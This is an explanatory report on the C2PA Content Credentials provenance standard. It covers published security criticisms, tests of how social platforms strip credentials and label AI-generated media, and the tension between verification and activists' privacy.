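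Two further faults come from the later specification and the products that use it. C2PA lets toolmakers leave parts of a file out of the hash, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out GPS data. The researchers changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They also found that a picture from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot program passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Such failures happen partly because a record without a timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. C2PA now lets someone add a timestamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired.

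The researchers also criticized the conformance program. C2PA says that the program holds products to "stringent technical and security requirements" and that its administrators vet them. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on companies' self-reports, that no one examined how a product worked or its source code, and that validators had no security requirements to meet. They studied an early version, but their account fits the self-assertion described at the launch.

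They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They want compulsory revocation checks, secure timestamps, protection for the whole file, consistent validators and independent audits before governments write C2PA into regulation. The Pixel 10 Pro and C2PA version 2.3 include some of their suggested changes, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. Their findings don't cover version 2.5.

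### More favorable assessments

The NSA and its partners had been more encouraging in January 2025. They urged organizations to start preparing, first by preserving metadata and then by helping develop the standard. They recommended the durable form of Content Credentials and praised C2PA for promptly correcting flaws. They also suggested using the credentials for crime scene photography and evidence collection, which are similar to the legal uses that Golaszewski and colleagues later advised against.

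The guidance came before the Nikon case and left the details of secure implementation out of its scope. C2PA still cites it as one of two public independent reviews of the specifications, while acknowledging that it hasn't requested any such review itself. The guidance's advice to experiment is compatible with the 2026 findings, but the guidance is weak evidence that the system is secure.

Young and colleagues are closer to the project, since they work at Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, and one of them, Paul England, also co-wrote the white paper. They consider signed provenance the best basis for high-confidence results, especially when combined with a watermark. But their favorable case assumes that a secure cloud service both creates and signs the content, as an AI image generator can. They conclude that high confidence isn't feasible when a conventional offline camera adds the provenance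 record.

The owner of a device may be the attacker, and on most personal computers the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that assembles the signed record. Hardware can stop a key from leaving the machine, but it does little to stop an unauthorized program from using the key there. Phones are better protected because they can report whether someone has tampered with the signing software.

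This weakness goes back to the 2020 design. When a camera maker signs on behalf of its customers, it vouches for devices owned by strangers, some of whom may want to deceive. The white paper's advice on protecting keys deals mostly with theft, but a dishonest owner can misuse the camera without stealing a key.

C2PA's security levels partly address this problem, because a certificate can now indicate how well the signing device was protected. In January 2026 there was still no guidance on how to show this to viewers. A platform that hides low-security results will discard genuine records from people with cheap cameras, but displaying all results the same way will give a camera that its owner can manipulate the same standing as a secure cloud service.

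## What it was meant to do for journalists, artists, activists and audiences

Rosenthol and colleagues illustrate their design with three cases: a news photograph, a composite artwork and an activist's phone footage. All three use the same assertions and claims and need cooperation from people or companies the initiative didn't control.

### A news photograph

A photojournalist sets a camera or capture app to the newspaper's preferences for authorship, location and time, registers with the device, and takes pictures. They then add details about the subjects and make light changes in an editing program. The newspaper's photo editor checks the incoming record, edits the picture under the newsroom's published guidelines, and passes it to a publishing system that carries the record through to the website.

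The newspaper can arrange all of this by choosing its tools, but it loses control when its social media manager posts the story. In Rosenthol and colleagues' account, a platform may compress or crop the picture, but the CAI metadata "survives these alterations" and the platform adds its own changes to the record. If others later share the picture without naming the newspaper, viewers can still find out who took it, when and for whom.

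For the attribution to survive compression, the platform would have to keep the old record and sign a new claim for the compressed copy. The workflow doesn't explain why a platform would do this.

Often there is also no provenance data to preserve. A columnist complained in PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) that "basically no photos published online" carried C2PA metadata. This was an impression rather than a count, but Castellanos and Santos, who work at WITNESS, a supporter of the technology, also wrote in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (2026) that most content still carries no provenance data.

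### What platforms do with the record

Washington Post reporters tested the premise that credentials survive posting to social media in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. No platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. YouTube's owner, Google, was on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

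A single clip can't show how often each platform fails, but eight failures out of eight are hard to put down to bad luck. Later tests mostly measured an easier task, detecting the data in an AI-generated file and labeling the post. The online publication Indicator reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that it had uploaded files from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's models to five platforms. Some failures began with the model's maker. Meta, another steering committee member, didn't seem to add Content Credentials to its own AI images and videos. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, the test took place in March 2026, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled everything from OpenAI.

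Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader test on September 21, 2026. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files, because some tools made only one kind. They uploaded the files to four platforms from an empty account and looked for automatic labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labeled 36 of 59 uploads (61 percent).

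| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The two tests used different files, so the table can't show exactly how much each platform improved. The 61 percent figure also includes seven uploads of two files that were made with the AI tool Luma and carried only a visible watermark. Without them, the platforms labeled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65 percent. TikTok missed an image from Adobe's tool, even though Adobe attaches C2PA data and TikTok lists that data among its detection methods.

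The white paper promised much more than a label. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. TikTok consistently attached C2PA data about its own AI label, and YouTube attached some to a few files. This is close to the 2020 idea of a platform signing for what it does, but the file's earlier history was mostly missing. Parsons conceded part of the problem, telling Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent" even though many platforms read the data.

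All these tests used AI-generated files. Platforms may want to detect those so they can warn users, but they have less reason to preserve a newspaper's caption and credit. Upload software that drops the record from an AI video will probably drop it from a news photograph too, because both records are stored in the same parts of the file.

Platforms may still change their approach. TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). But by December, Instagram was making creators more responsible for labeling AI content (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026).

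### A composite artwork

The artist in the second workflow combines existing pictures or starts from a blank canvas. Before beginning, they turn off the detailed edit history and the thumbnails of work in progress, which could reveal trade techniques. If they use AI to turn the picture into a scene that never happened, the program records only "before" and "after" versions. The artist posts the finished work to a marketplace or stock site that supports the system. Viewers can click an icon to see the artist's name, the date and some thumbnails, and follow a link to whatever else the artist has made public.

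The artist has to choose these settings early, since version 1.0 of the C2PA specification doesn't let anyone redact the record of edits later.

Rosenthol and colleagues assume that distributors have "strong incentives to inspect and preserve attribution". This is plausible for stock sites, which sell licenses and need to know whom to pay, but much less so for social platforms. Ginsburg (2016), a law professor at Columbia University, had already described platforms that removed authorship details from photographs. As a result, photographers lost credit, and people who wanted to license a picture had trouble finding its owner. The white paper's plan therefore depended on social platforms ending an established practice, and the tests of 2025 and 2026 suggest that most haven't.

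New laws have also narrowed what an artist can keep secret. A C2PA record has a field for whether the content came from a camera, AI, or both, as in a photograph with an AI-generated background. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, rules in the European Union and California rely heavily on this information. An artist can still hide the layers and the order of the edits, but perhaps not the use of AI.

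Disclosing AI use can also put creators at a disadvantage. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts labeled as AI-generated, and note that this could discourage creators from disclosing. An illustrator who used AI for only one corner of a poster could lose part of their audience by saying so.

### An activist's footage

The third workflow begins with someone who films an abuse on a phone, perhaps offline and in a heavily surveilled place. A few activists will use a specialist app such as ProofMode, but Rosenthol and colleagues expect most to use the phone's own camera. The signed record goes into the file. The activist may send the video to an organization they know, or post it on WhatsApp or Twitter, where a newsroom or human rights group finds it later. Whichever organization receives or finds the video checks the author, time and location, tries to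 contact the source, blurs faces if necessary, and publishes it.

The activist's video depends on platforms even more than the news photograph does. A newsroom that finds the video on a messaging app may have only the copy that the app delivered, whereas a newspaper that posts a picture still has the signed original on its own website.

Verification also conflicts with safety. A newsroom most wants to know the author, time and location, but these details could also lead the police to the activist. If the activist leaves out their name and redacts the precise location, the newsroom can still check the rest of the record. But it has less to compare with maps, weather reports and other footage, and it may have no way to reach the person who filmed. The white paper acknowledges that a newsroom may not get enough from the source to feel comfortable publishing.

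The white paper nevertheless expresses the hope that the record would make the source, "rather than the institutions publishing the asset", the trusted party. That seems too optimistic when the source is anonymous. A viewer who knows only that an unnamed phone recorded a video on a certain day still has to rely on the newsroom's judgment about what it shows.

### Names, pseudonyms and second thoughts

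The white paper addresses this conflict by making the identity assertion optional. The assertion holds an identifier written as a web-style address, such as a researcher's ORCID number or a decentralized identifier (DID), which its owner can prove they control without a central registry. The identifier doesn't have to lead to a legal name, so an activist could build a reputation under a pseudonym, but anyone could then connect all the videos that carry the identifier.

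People can also stay anonymous to viewers more easily than to the organization that signs. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines a photographer who documents abuses and wants to show that they work for a news agency without revealing who they are. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government could force it to hand over the name. Signing "on behalf of" the photographer, as the 2020 design recommends, doesn't protect against this if the agency keeps a record of who took each picture.

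Rosenthol and colleagues designed the system to let people add any assertion later. An activist who isn't sure about the danger could therefore film without giving a name and claim the video after leaving the country. The late claim would be more convincing if the original record already carried a pseudonymous DID, since the activist could prove that they control it. Without one, anyone who had downloaded the video could make the same claim.

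Redaction protects people only if they do it before sharing a file. According to the white paper, once a file is "into the wild", nobody can change the information inside the copies. A cloud host may be able to delete assertions that it stores, but other people may have already saved them.

This makes the platforms' stripping of attribution records less clearly a failure. It deprives a photojournalist of credit, but it can also protect an activist who forgot to remove a name. That accidental protection would disappear if the record reliably survived every platform or if a watermark let others recover it.

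C2PA first gave personal identity a more central role in its system, then moved it out. Its security guidance for version 1.4 bases trust decisions on "the identity of the actor" associated with the signing key. In the guidance for version 2.0, C2PA replaced "actor" with "claim generator", the software or device that produces the claim. The new wording matches how signing usually works and avoids implying that a signature vouches for a person.

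People who want their names attached to a file now use a separate specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). *Identity Assertion* (version 1.0, approved in September 2024) lets the holder of a credential prove control of a digital identity and state what role they played in making the file. In the 2020 design, the certificate holder had to establish who the person was, but CAWG's version lets a photographer use their own credential while Adobe or a camera maker signs the manifest.

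### WITNESS in 2020 and 2026

WITNESS, which had helped write the white paper, assessed it the day it came out. WITNESS approved of optional identity, redaction and the option not to use cloud storage, and cited the activist workflow as evidence that the design accounted for vulnerable people.

WITNESS worried mostly about what others would do with the system. Governments already using "fake news" laws against critics might use it for surveillance, and companies might use it to collect data. WITNESS also worried that people without the new tools would face a heavier burden of proof. It called one version of this problem a "ratchet effect", in which a new technology makes older ones look bad, and thought it almost impossible to avoid.

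WITNESS returned to the subject in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in Geneva on July 8, 2026. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), about thirty experts reviewed the report, which sets out seven scenarios and traces harm to regulatory misuse, "architectural capture" and implementation failures. Phillips's *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (2026) describes one scenario in which a government keeps someone out of a job verifying content because of their views.

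Masnick quotes another scenario at length in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026). A documentary filmmaker installs editing software that her distributors require, and enters her name, email address and country during setup. By default, the software uses the CAWG extension to attach her account details to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Months later, she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organize. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

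The filmmaker is fictional, so the story isn't evidence of how often this happens. It does show that one default setting could expose her, even though identity is optional in the specification and nobody attacks the software. Software with that default would conflict with C2PA's own principle of informed consent, but that wouldn't help her once the clip had left her computer.

The fear of government misuse has persisted and become more specific. WITNESS argues that, without any change to the C2PA specification, a state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. A state can demand names without C2PA, but the standard adds a ready-made format that ties a name to a particular file with a signature, which makes the connection harder to dispute.

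WITNESS also warns that a body of work can reveal someone's identity even when no single file does. Someone who collects the times, places and device details from months of an activist's pictures could map the activist's movements. Redacting one dangerous location doesn't prevent this, because each remaining detail looks harmless by itself.

C2PA accepts that several of these harms are possible. Its *Due Diligence Actions* lists laws that force journalists to identify themselves, and obstacles that keep niche and open-source tools off the Trust List. C2PA based its harm assessment partly on WITNESS's work, so their agreement is only partly independent. They differ more over the remedy. C2PA can write rules for tools, but it can't stop a parliament from making an optional field compulsory. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* therefore argues for legal and institutional safeguards alongside the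 technical standard.

### What the audience sees

The white paper recommends showing viewers information in layers, with the main facts in a small display and the rest available to anyone who wants more. It suggests starting with who modified the file, when and how, and grouping the entries in longer histories by whether a device, a program or a human fact-checker made them. A good display would also show that some facts are more dependable than others, since a camera can record which lens it used directly but relies on outside signals for its location.

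Putting "who" near the top suits a newspaper but may work against activists. An anonymous video would show a blank or an unfamiliar pseudonym in one of the most prominent places, and viewers could mistake this safety measure for a reason to distrust the video.

The strictest display rule is that the icon should mean only that CAI data "is present and verified" and should not suggest that the content is authentic. If the file and its data don't match, the display should make this clear. Viewers may now see a small "cr" badge that opens the metadata. On Instagram and YouTube, some AI labels appear only in a post's description, where few people are likely to look. People can also check files themselves. The EBU, the association of public broadcasters, notes that Google's Gemini can read Content Credentials and that OpenAI released its own checking tool in 2026.

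Experiments can test whether viewers understand the icon's limited meaning. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed each participant six news previews with images, either without a label or with a provenance label at one of three levels of detail. The labels made images seem more transparent and credible and raised trust in the news source.

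News publishers will welcome this result, but it also fits the white paper's warning about overtrust. An accurate label on the photograph of the staged street fight might also make the false story of a riot more believable. Higher average trust is an improvement only if viewers get better at telling which pictures to trust.

AI labels have a different problem, which is that they can mislead viewers as well as help them. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels informed viewers and helped counter misinformation, and others in which they lowered belief in true claims illustrated with AI images. Labeling some AI content could also make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. This last effect is especially troubling when labeling is patchy. Platforms had labeled only a third of the deepfakes that the researchers identified in the posts they collected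 on elections, war and similar topics.

One feature in the white paper deals directly with misleading context. It would let fact-checkers attach their findings to a file as an assertion, using ClaimReview, an existing machine-readable format for fact-checks. A viewer who opened the record of the staged fight might then learn that there had been no riot.

The fact-check would reach only people who received a copy made after the fact-checker added it, and only if the platform kept the record. Someone spreading the false story could share an earlier copy. The Trust List wouldn't show readers which fact-checks to believe, since a propagandist can use the same approved program as a careful fact-checker.
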